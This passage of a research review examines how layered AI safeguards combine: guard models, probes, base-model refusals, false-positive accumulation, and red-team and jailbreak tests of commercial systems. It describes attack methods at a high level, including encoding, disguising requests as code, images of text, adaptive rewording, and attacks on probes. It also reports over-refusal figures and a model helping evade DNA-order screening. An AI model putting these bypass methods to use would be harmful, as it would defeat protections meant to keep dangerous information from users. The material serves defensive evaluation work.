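- **Shared vulnerability by task:** the harmful tasks for which an attacker can get past each layer separately, using a different prompt for each layer if necessary.
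- **Co-failure on the same input:** how often one prompt gets past both layers, which is the quantity in the formula.
- **Success against the assembled system:** the attack success rate when the attacker targets the whole system.

Suppose that for each of ten tasks, an attacker finds an encoded prompt that the guard passes and a plain prompt that the model answers. Each layer on its own is vulnerable on all ten tasks. But the model can't decode the encoded prompts and the guard blocks the plain ones, so none of the 20 prompts gets past both layers.

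Separate searches can also make the layers look more different than they are. Suppose a search against the guard succeeds only on tasks 1 to 5, and a search against the model succeeds only on tasks 6 to 10. The search against the model may never have tried the five prompts that got past the guard, and the model might comply with all of them. The combined system would then be vulnerable on five tasks, even though the two searches had no successful task in common.

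An attacker's success rate depends on how co-failures are spread across tasks, so even an accurate co-failure rate isn't enough to predict it. If 100 tasks have ten fixed prompts each and 40 of the 1,000 prompts get past both layers, the co-failure rate is 4%. An attacker who tries every prompt succeeds on 4% of the tasks if those 40 prompts belong to four tasks, but on 40% if each belongs to a different task.

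Combining the layers can change the inputs they receive. For example, a system might decode unusual text for the guard and pass the decoded version on to the base model. The model then receives a plain English version of a request it could not have read in encoded form, so tests of the model on encoded text no longer apply. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that estimates based on separate layers generally overstated the combined system's safety.

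The 4% and 9% in the running example are co-failure rates on a fixed set of requests, so, like other static results, they aren't an upper bound on an adaptive attacker's success rate.

### How false positives combine

A single false positive is enough to stop a harmless request. Suppose the guard wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests and the base model wrongly refuses 3%. If these mistakes are independent, 0.98 × 0.97 = 95.06% of harmless requests get through, so the two layers together wrongly stop 4.94%. In general, with false positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂:

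P(either stops a harmless request) = *f*₁ + *f*₂ − P(both stop it)

The total share of harmless requests blocked or refused ranges from 3%, if the guard blocks only requests that the model would refuse anyway, to 5%, if the two layers never make the same mistake. At a correlation of 0.34, it is about 4.1%. Overlap therefore reduces the number of harmless requests refused, but it weakens security when both layers miss the same harmful requests. The correlation between false refusals can differ from the correlation between misses, so testers have to measure both.

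The overlap in misses also affects how many harmless requests a guard blocks for each harmful answer it prevents. If false positives are independent, the guard in this example blocks an extra 1.94% of harmless requests that the model would have answered. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the guard and model miss harmful requests at the earlier rates of 40% and 10%. The guard then blocks about 320 extra harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents if their misses are independent, and about 1,940 if their misses have a correlation of 0.34.

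False positives accumulate as a developer adds layers. Five layers that each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests will together block 9.6% if their mistakes are independent. If the layers miss many of the same harmful requests, users may get little extra protection. The combined false positive rate can also be higher than separate tests of each layer suggest. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the full system refused some harmless prompts that no single layer had blocked, because some of the layers changed how the model responded.

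## Experiments on guards and refusals together

### The same guard on two base models

Researchers can see how much a guard's blocking overlaps with a model's own refusals by putting the same guard in front of two models, one of which refuses much more often. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *0%, 45%, or 99%* with InternVL3 8B and Pixtral 12B, two open models that read text and images. The table shows their results for three input guards on 100 plainly worded harmful requests.

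| Guard | Requests blocked | Harmful answers from InternVL3, without → with guard | Harmful answers from Pixtral, without → with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 5 → 0 | 45 → 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 99 | 5 → 0 | 45 → 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 81 | 5 → 5 | 45 → 9 |

WildGuard blocked every request in both set-ups, which prevented 45 harmful answers from Pixtral but only 5 from InternVL3. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 requests to InternVL3 without reducing the number of harmful answers.

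Llama Guard 3 missed 19 requests. If its misses were independent of the models' refusals, about nine harmful answers would remain on Pixtral and about one on InternVL3. The Pixtral estimate fits the observed result, but all five of InternVL3's harmful answers remained. A model with strong refusals may answer mainly the requests whose harm is hard to recognise, and the guard may miss those too, but five answers are too few to be sure.

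WildGuard's perfect score also came with many false positives. It blocked 78 of 100 harmless requests chosen to look harmful, and 13 of 100 harmless requests that were more ordinary. Llama Guard 3 blocked 10 and 1, respectively. WildGuard's extra blocks would add little safety for an operator running InternVL3.

The researchers also disguised the requests as computer code or logical notation. WildGuard blocked only 28–30% of these requests, reducing attack success from 39–60% to 25–48%, depending on the model and the disguise. If the guard and the models failed independently, multiplying their failure rates would give an attack success rate of 27–43%, which is roughly in line with the observed results.

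The models themselves refused 34 to 44 of every 100 disguised requests after the guard had passed them. Reporting only total refusals would credit all of these to the guard. Separating the guard's refusals from the model's takes no extra work, because the tester knows the fixed message that the guard returns when it blocks. Zhang and colleagues also warn that some test software makes it easy to give the guard the plain request behind the disguise, which a deployed guard would never receive. When they did this deliberately, WildGuard blocked 98 of 100 requests and attack success fell to 1%.

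When the plain requests were sent as images of text, the two text-only guards blocked none of them. InternVL3's own refusals still kept harmful answers to between 7 and 9 per 100, while Pixtral gave about 60 per 100. Adding GuardReasoner-VL, which can read images, reduced Pixtral's rate to 2 per 100.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmful requests, first one at a time and then together. They chose Vicuna 7B as their main base model because its refusals are weak. If attacks almost never succeeded, there would be too few failures to compare.

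One safeguard was a guard model with eight billion parameters that read both requests and responses. Two were activation probes, one reading a middle layer of the base model and the other an early layer. Two simple filters looked for improbable text and unusual tokens. A standing instruction made the base model more likely to refuse. The last, a "perturbation vote", had the model answer four slightly misspelled copies of each request. It then checked whether most of the answers were refusals and returned an answer from the majority.

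Two automated adversaries then attacked each set-up, adapting to its safeguard. The first searched for framing text to add around the request and tried a median of 720 candidates per request. The second, a language model, reworded the request after reading the replies and tried a median of 24. Each attack ran three times with different random choices, so each figure is based on 300 attempts. The last column of the table gives the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered, including those that Vicuna itself refused.

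| Safeguard added to Vicuna | Success, added framing | Success, rewording | Success, plain requests | Harmless requests unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 7% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 0% | 26% |
| Standing instruction | 75% | 7% | 3% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | 65% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| Probe, middle layer | 73% | 21% | 3% | 26% |
| Probe, early layer | 75% | 21% | 3% | 15% |
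| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 7% | 8% |
| Unusual-token filter | 74% | 24% | 7% | 8% |

The guard cut the success rate of attacks that added framing from 74% to 3%. The perturbation vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no detectable difference. Attack success was slightly higher with two of those five than with the unprotected model. However, the searches against protected models started from prompts that had already worked on the unprotected model, so the higher rates don't show that the safeguards helped the attacker.

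The guard did far worse against rewording. The adversary succeeded in 19% of attempts against the guard and 22% against the bare model. That gap is only nine attempts in 300, which could be chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of the attempts failed against the guard, but 78% also failed without it.

They suggest that the guard treated added framing as a sign of an attack but classified many of the reworded requests as harmless. This weakness had not shown up in three earlier tests, which used plain wording, an optimised string and added framing. The guard blocked 96% to 98% of requests in each.

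The standing instruction did nothing against added framing, but it cut the success rate of rewording from 22% to 7%, the best result of any safeguard against rewording. It contains no classifier and works only by strengthening the model's refusals. However, it also left more harmless requests unanswered than any other safeguard.

The middle-layer probe is another example of a block rate that overstates protection. It blocked 89% of the plain harmful requests but reduced harmful answers only from 7% to 3%, because Vicuna rarely gave harmful answers to those requests even without the probe.

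### A base model with stronger refusals

The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, which refuses far more readily. The table uses the adversary that added framing.

| | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no safeguards | 74% | 15% |
| Attack success, guard only | 3% | 1% |
| Attack success, six safeguards without the guard | 57% | 6% |
| Attack success, all seven | 2% | 0% |
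| Harmless requests unanswered, no safeguards | 8% | 50% |
| Harmless requests unanswered, all seven | 83% | 100% |

The guard prevented about 71 harmful answers per 100 attempts on Vicuna and about 13 on Llama 2, where fewer attacks succeeded to begin with. It stopped a similar share of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, 96% on Vicuna and 91% on Llama 2.

Llama 2 refuses too often to be a good model for an operator to copy, though. It refused half of the harmless requests with no safeguard added. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests chosen to test excessive refusal, it refused 88%, compared with 16% for Vicuna. Some of its resistance to attacks may come from refusing almost anything that sounds sensitive.

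The 15% also understates how vulnerable Llama 2 was. The search against the perturbation vote happened to find stronger prompts, and Llama 2 on its own gave harmful answers to 42% of them. The two models' refusals therefore probably differ less than 74% against 15% suggests, and the guard may improve on Llama 2's refusals by more than 13 points.

On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 attack prompts that the researchers collected from all their searches. But it barely changed the results, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The unusual-token filter blocked only 295 of the 800 but changed the outcome much more often.

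### Did the safeguards fail together?

The researchers tested whether pairs of safeguards shared weaknesses by comparing which of the 100 harmful requests an attacker could get past each one. Two attacks may succeed on the same requests simply because those requests are easy, so the researchers first set a baseline by running the same attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguards. The average correlation between the successes of two runs was 0.62.

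Among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was less than 0.03 above the baseline, which varied from 0.56 to 0.66 between pairs of runs. So none of these pairs of safeguards failed together measurably more than two runs of one attack on an unprotected model did. The result was the same for the reworded attacks, where the baseline was 0.30.

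The experiment therefore gives no basis for attributing the overlap to similarities between the safeguards. It also doesn't show that the safeguards were independent, since correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 are high. Adjusting for how easily the bare model answered each request removed 71% of the average correlation on Vicuna and 34% on Llama 2. The Llama 2 result is much less certain because its three baseline estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50.

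Pairs that included the guard had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11. The guard rarely failed against added framing, so there were few failures to correlate, and the low values are weak evidence of useful diversity.

These correlations measure whether safeguards were vulnerable on the same tasks, rather than to the same prompts, because the attacker could use a different prompt against each safeguard. The researchers also tested every safeguard on the same 800 prompts. In that test, the improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.00 on Vicuna because neither blocked a single prompt. On its own, that number could be misread as evidence that the two safeguards shared a deep flaw.

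The shared prompts also allow a rough check of whether the guard tended to miss the requests that Vicuna would answer. Without safeguards, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 73.5% of the prompts. The guard passed 14 of the 800, and the published rate implies that about 11 of these led to harmful answers. If the guard's misses were independent of Vicuna's failures to refuse, the expected number would be about 10. With only 14 misses, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible, and the guard's results under the rewording adversary could differ considerably.

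### The assembled system

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately might predict that a harmful request will get past the whole system only if it got past every safeguard individually. For the six safeguards without the guard, this method predicted 47% attack success on Vicuna, but attacks on the combined six succeeded 57% of the time. The best single safeguard of the six had a 65% attack success rate, so combining them lowered the rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the predicted 18. Four pairs of safeguards were also tested, and none did better than the stronger member of the pair alone.

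All seven safeguards together let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone, a difference too small to detect. But adding the other six raised the share of harmless requests that went unanswered from 26% to 83%, so for this model and this adversary they did much more harm than good.

Testing each safeguard separately also underestimated how often the assembled system would refuse harmless requests. Out of 100 harmless requests, the system refused the 60 that at least one safeguard had refused by itself and another 23 that none had. It also refused 398 of the 400 harmless requests in the separate set. The researchers attribute these extra refusals to the standing instruction and the perturbation vote, both of which change the base model's input.

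### Old models and noisy graders

Both base models are small and date from 2023, and each attack used a single message. Alotaibi and Ahmed don't claim that the results apply to current commercial systems. Their method also works poorly when defences are good, because a correlation between failures means little if one layer almost never fails.

The automatic grader is another source of uncertainty. When it graded the same text twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. One of the researchers also labelled 618 responses, most of them difficult to grade automatically, and judged 494 to be harmful, compared with 402 under automatic grading. Using the human labels where they existed raised measured attack success by up to six percentage points per safeguard. This could matter for the perturbation vote, which had lowered attack success by only nine points, but it can't explain the drop from 74%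 to 3% with the guard.

Results for the same model and requests can differ far more between studies. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, also gave Vicuna the same benchmark's 100 plain harmful requests and counted 58% as successful within five tries, while Alotaibi and Ahmed found 7%. The two studies used different graders, settings and numbers of tries, so comparisons within one study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

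### Choosing and combining guards

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested six guards around Qwen3 14B, an open model that almost always gives in to harmful requests. The guards therefore had to do nearly all the blocking. Each guard checked both the input and the output. The researchers set the thresholds so that every system blocked 15% of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high for most products, so the results are favourable to the guards.

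The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the tester tried 40 persuasive rewordings of each request and needed only one to work. The first set covers general harms such as fraud and harassment, and the second contains only requests whose answers could cause severe harm.

| Guard on input and output | General harmful requests | Most harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 9B with instructions | 12% | 0% |
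| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B with instructions | 33% | 1% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 64% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% |

The best guard was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model given only instructions and a few examples. It beat ShieldGemma, a version of the same model fine-tuned for safety classification. Part of Gemma 2's advantage may come from its instructions, which were to ignore any stated purpose and judge only whether the information could help someone cause harm. These instructions suited the test because its requests came with persuasive reasons.

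Random spelling changes were much less effective. They succeeded on 62% of the most harmful requests without a guard, but on no more than 4% with any of the six guards. In an adaptive test of the Gemma 2 system, attack success on the most harmful requests rose from 0% to 71%.

Adding more guards of the same type brings diminishing returns. Luo and Han measured the share of successful attacks that each defence removed, averaged over five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Four output guards separately removed 67%, 71%, 16% and 67%. Together they left 12% of the attacks, compared with the roughly 3% expected if their failures were independent.

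Input and output guards overlapped less in the attacks they missed. Two input guards stopped 82% of otherwise successful attacks, and two output guards stopped 84%. With all four in place, 5% of those attacks still succeeded, compared with about 3% if the two pairs failed independently. These calculations are rough because they multiply averages, and some of the apparent overlap can come from mixing easy and hard attacks.

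Yang found a similar benefit from combining different kinds of checks on an AI agent's actions. Text-matching rules caught 86 dangerous actions that sets of three language-model judges had missed, while a fourth judge caught 22. These totals add up results from four different sets of judges and count a referral to a human as a miss. If a referral counts as a catch, the gap narrows to 31 versus 21.

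There is less evidence about newer base models. Luo and Han tried their four-guard combination on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where it removed 92% and 96% of successful attacks. It also blocked 8% and 7% of 250 harmless requests chosen to look harmful, and neither model had refused any of these alone. A smaller pair of input guards blocked only 1.2% of the harmless requests and still removed 90% and 85% of the attacks. They left out the strongest commercial models because attacks on them almost never succeeded in pilot runs, leaving guards little to improve. They also chose their attacks by testing models without guards, so the results don't show what an attacker could do by adapting to the combination.

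*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports a more modest gain for an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5. The agent failed 151 of 580 scenarios. A guard turned 30 of those failures into successes, leaving four fifths of them uncorrected, and wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 scenarios that the agent had handled correctly. The overall success rate rose from 74% to 79%. The failures include poor use of tools as well as unsafe behaviour, so these figures do not measure how many harmful requests the guard would stop.

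None of these experiments completely isolates the effect of refusals. Vicuna and Llama 2 differ in more than their refusal training, as do InternVL3 and Pixtral. A cleaner test would be to weaken only the refusals of one open model and run the same guard on both versions.

### Blocking only what the model would follow

If the base model would resist an attack anyway, a guard could let the input through and avoid interrupting the user. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a guard for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model has to process, such as a web page or a customer review. Blocking the page or review also stops the user's task, which may be legitimate.

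BASIS uses two probes on the base model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text influences the model's computation. For each attention head, it adds up the attention on the developer's instructions (*S*ᵢ) and on the outside material (*S*_d). It then calculates:

*ρ* = *S*ᵢ / (*S*ᵢ + *S*_d)

A value near 1 means that the head attends mostly to the developer's instructions. One probe uses these ratios to estimate the probability that the material contains an injected instruction, and the other uses them to estimate the probability that the model will follow it. BASIS blocks the input only if both probabilities exceed their thresholds. The probes run before the model starts writing.

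The researchers trained the second probe by running attacks on the base model and recording which ones worked. In one test, Qwen3 8B had to judge whether texts were positive or negative, with only basic instructions from the developer. Of 500 inputs with injected instructions, 322 did not change the model's behaviour.

| Rule | Harmless injections blocked (of 322) | Successful injections missed (of 178) |
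|---|---|---|
| Block every detected injection | 322 | 0 |
| Block only if the model is likely to follow it | about 40 | 8 |

The second rule saved about 280 legitimate tasks and let eight successful attacks through. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the attacks can do. A wrong label on a product review is a minor problem, but an agent with access to a bank account could do serious damage after a single missed attack.

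The benefit also varied with the task and the developer's instructions. With the two strongest sets of instructions, none of the 500 injections worked, and BASIS blocked at most one. Across six models and four tasks, BASIS caught 93% of the injections that would have worked and needlessly blocked 18% of those that the model would have resisted. Translation was the hardest task, where BASIS needlessly blocked about 31%.

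BASIS lets a detected injection through when it predicts that the model will resist it. The main risk is that this prediction is wrong, because then neither defence stops the attack. In a test with slightly stronger instructions, ordinary injections got through 0.6% of the time. When attackers could see the probes' scores and optimised their text to mislead the second probe, 12 of 50 attacks (24%) got through. The test was small and the attackers were unusually well informed, but they targeted the prediction that BASIS's rule depends on.

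A developer who updates the base model would also have to collect new attack results and retrain the second probe, because the new version may resist different injections.

These results concern prompt injection and may not carry over to directly harmful requests. When a guard lets through an injection that the model resists, the user can still finish a legitimate task. Letting through a harmful request that the model will refuse gains the user little, because it mostly replaces a block with a refusal. The rule also would not fix the guard's ordinary false positives. If a guard mistakes a nurse's question about lethal doses for a harmful request, a prediction that the model will answer is not evidence that the answer would be harmful.

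## Red-team tests of deployed safeguards

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to test it. Testers usually can't switch each layer of a commercial system on and off, as researchers can with open models, so they attack the finished product and often see only the result.

### People against Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on examples generated from written rules. Sharma and colleagues gave the testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

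However, they were attacking an early prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours over about a week on eight levels of questions. Four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak. Successes were rare for the hours spent, but a real attacker could have shared that jailbreak with others.

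The second generation, described by Cunningham and colleagues, did better. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, paid testers found one vulnerability that the team rated as high-risk, and no universal jailbreak.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, showed that automated search could defeat both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier that protects GPT-5. The Institute's researchers also said that the base models' own refusals were much easier to get past than the classifiers.

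Many experiments with off-the-shelf guards suggest the opposite. For example, Llama Guard 3 prevented none of InternVL3's harmful answers to plain requests, so all of the protection came from InternVL3's own refusals.

The difference probably comes from how developers build the guards. An off-the-shelf guard has to cover many broad categories for many customers. Anthropic trained its guards on a few narrow subjects, using many kinds of altered examples, and the newer ones read the whole exchange. Anthropic can also use a strict threshold on weapons questions because few users ask them. A specialised guard may be the strongest layer in its own subject and do nothing elsewhere, so it makes little sense to ask whether guards in general are stronger than refusals.

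### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that consistently gets accurate harmful information out of a model over many interactions, which is harder than getting one offensive answer.

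The time experts need to find a jailbreak has risen sharply in some cases. For biological misuse, they took about 40 times as long with one model as with another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

The comparison covers only two models and one subject, and the UK AI Security Institute reports rising times only for some models and some categories of request. Davies credits the improvement to dedicated engineering, which would explain why it is so uneven. A developer that has focused mostly on biology may have left its safeguards in other subjects largely unchanged.

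Several hours of expert time is also a small obstacle for a well-funded attacker. It would be a bigger one for someone without the Institute's experience, unless an expert had already published a working jailbreak.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI ran the same fixed inputs against several commercial models in June and July 2026. The team started with 67 known jailbreak techniques, most from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced tester then put together another 500 by hand, without tuning them to any particular model.

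The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 requests. Half asked for dangerous technical details without giving a purpose, and half were openly harmful. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for a model if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Average cost of each, random search |
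|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's combinations were universal far more often than random ones against the two weaker systems. The shares were 77% and about 6% for Grok 4.5, and 46% and about 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the expert mostly succeeded in the same domains where random search had done well, so a low-effort random search was enough to find the weak points.

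The tests also found no universal jailbreaks for two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Newer versions were not always more robust. In biology, ten of the expert's combinations were universal for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more.

The team screened the combinations first because running all of them on every request would have cost too much. A combination had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, before the team ran it on all 72. The screening probably discarded few effective combinations, because one that works 75% of the time would pass the first screen about 97% of the time.

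The automatic grader is a bigger concern. People checked 600 of its verdicts and found that it had missed 23.6% of the responses they considered successful jailbreaks. If that rate held across all requests, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of them to score 75%. In biology the grader missed 33%, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67% on average, below the 75% mark.

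The grader's failure to count some successful attempts could help explain why none of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology. It can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4.3 had ten in biology under the same grader. The grader probably misses fewer of the clear, detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces. Still, the counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are more likely to be too low than too high, since the grader wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes.

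The grader's misses matter less for the Claude and GPT models. People read 100 randomly chosen responses from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks.

### Which layer stopped the requests

FAR.AI also sent each request in its plain form ten times to each model. Some requests were rejected before the model wrote anything, which suggests an input guard. The table gives the average share rejected this way, followed by whether FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak in that domain.

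| Subject of the requests | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82%, none | 99%, none | 90%, none | 100%, none |
| Cyber | 0%, found | 0%, found | 88%, none | 100%, none |
| Chemical | 39%, found | 1%, found | 1%, none | 100%, none |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%, found | 0%, found | 11%, none | 100%, none |
| Explosives | 0%, found | 0%, found | 8%, none | 100%, none |

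FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the nine cases where the system rejected more than 80% of plain requests up front. It found at least one in eight of the other eleven cases. This fits the Institute's remark that good classifiers are harder to get past than refusals. The correlation doesn't show that input guards prevented the jailbreaks, though, because a developer that builds a strong input guard for a subject probably also works harder on its other safeguards for that subject.

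The three exceptions all involve GPT-5.6 Sol, which rarely rejected chemical, radiological or explosives requests up front but still resisted the attacks. A later safeguard must have protected it. This could be the model's own refusals, an output guard or a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, but the test can't distinguish between them.

The models answered almost no harmful requests without a jailbreak. None of them answered any of the 180 openly harmful requests in ten tries. Of the 180 technical requests, Grok 4.5 answered 15 at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Grok's 15 fit the pattern Karne found in guards, which stop a request more easily when it states its purpose bluntly.

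The team then asked each model to label every request as harmful or harmless, without answering it. Of the 1,440 labels, 1,439 were "harmful"; the exception was Grok 4.5's label for an explosives request. Timm and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak tests mostly measure whether the safeguards keep refusing, rather than whether the models can recognise harm.

That conclusion is too strong for two reasons. The labelling test counted a blocked or refused attempt as a "harmful" label. Since Claude Fable 5's system rejected every plain request, many of its labels may be blocks by a guard rather than judgements by the model. The models also saw only the plain wording. A model that recognises a plain request as harmful may fail to recognise it inside a jailbreak, in which case the jailbreak works by hiding the harm. The test does rule out the simplest excuse for Grok and Gemini, that their developers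 consider these requests acceptable.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

To get the $58 and $278 in the first table, FAR.AI divided its spending on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That spending works out to roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, however, and 63 successes may include many near-copies of the same idea. A second calculation therefore imagines an attacker who draws combinations at random and tries each one on eight requests. If it works on at least half, the attacker tests it on up to 103 requests in total, and stops at the first combination that proves universal. The expected cost is:

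cost = *c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (*N* / *W*) × *r*

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt and *s* is the share of combinations that pass the first screen. If 10% pass, the attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per combination. *N* is the number of combinations FAR.AI tested and *W* is the number it would expect to pass both steps, so the attacker has to test an average of *N*/*W* combinations to find one that passes both. The factor *r* is at least 1 and raises the cost when the successful combinations share most of their parts. The figure of 103 is the smallest sample that can reliably distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.

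Outside biology, this gives a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the eight-request screen would pay $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The costs for individual domains depend heavily on how they are calculated. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, cyberattacks were Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per universal jailbreak. In the second calculation, they were the most expensive of Grok 4.5's four vulnerable domains, at $206. But the ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried.

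When FAR.AI finds no universal jailbreak, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The team instead sets *W* to 3, based on a standard statistical rule. If an event never happens in a series of independent tries, one can be 95% confident that the expected number of events in such a series is at most −ln(0.05), or about 3. The resulting cost of $14,200 is a lower bound because the true value of *W* may be much smaller, or zero.

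The formula produces an average cost, although FAR.AI presents the result as the least an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. A lucky attacker could spend much less. If the average were exactly $14,200, someone who spent a tenth of that would have about a 10% chance of success.

The bound also can't show which of the two strongest systems is better, because it is $14,200 for all 12 combinations of model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's headline claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold compares this bound with the simple average of $58. If both figures come from the second calculation, the cost for the strongest systems is at least 139 times the cost for Grok 4.5 in chemistry and at least 69 times in cyberattacks.

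By the same rule, after 1,000 failures, up to 0.3% of random combinations could still be universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. With more than 100 million possible combinations, 0.3% would be at least 300,000 jailbreaks. There may be none, but a random sample of this size is too small to show that.

### What the fixed inputs leave out

All 1,500 inputs were written in advance, including the second message that some of them sent after the model's first reply. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the target, because running them for each model and request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can work especially well against the most robust systems, where the success of fixed attacks tends to level off.

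The gap therefore matters most for the two models with perfect results. The Institute's defeat of Constitutional Classifiers by automated search shows that the gap can matter in practice, although that work predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's expert also chose all 500 combinations beforehand, and so couldn't learn from failures as a human attacker would.

Even models that resist single-message attacks well can do much worse in a conversation. In Cisco's tests, the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2% with single messages to 11% in conversations where the attacker adapted to the model's replies. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 3% to 25%. Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Grok 4.1 Fast's rate in conversations was 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on.

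FAR.AI also didn't test harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would have received a perfect score. This matters for Claude Fable 5 because its guard was blocking almost all biology questions at the time. The model had returned from a suspension with a new classifier only about two weeks before the test (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic relaxed the biology guard in August (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), so FAR.AI's biology result applies to a stricter guard than the one users have had since then.

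FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so some of the successful jailbreaks may have produced confident but wrong answers. That wouldn't change the ranking much unless the answers from Grok and Gemini were wrong nearly every time.

### Newer models

FAR.AI's July comparison doesn't include the models released in November 2026. Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt gets past a system's safeguards, using both single messages and conversations.

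| Model | Chemical weapons, breaks per attempt | Biological weapons, breaks per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low for a single attempt, but repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If attempts were independent, someone who tried a biological request 20 times would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once with GPT-6.2 Astra and a 72% chance with Gemini 4 Neon.

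A safeguard can also have a low break rate and no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal only if one input works on three quarters of the requests in a domain, whereas Gray Swan counts every isolated success. Gray Swan's figure is more relevant to an attacker who needs only one answer, and FAR.AI's is more relevant to one who needs help through a long project.

Attack success rates in public contests span a similar range. In a contest that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, contestants attacked 24 models without knowing which was which. They broke the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4%.

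Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI let SecureBio, an outside group that assesses biological risks, examine the layers separately by giving it several versions of the model, including one with the biology guards switched off. In one test, SecureBio asked for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all such requests even without guards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that the first version of the new model refused only 2.1% of them. In some cases, the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and helped anyway, which could still teach a user how to evade the checks.

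With the full safeguards on, the guards blocked every request, so the system's refusal rate stayed at 100% throughout. A tester who saw only the finished product would have found nothing wrong, even though the base model had almost stopped refusing requests on this task. If someone had got past the guards, the model would have refused few of their requests.

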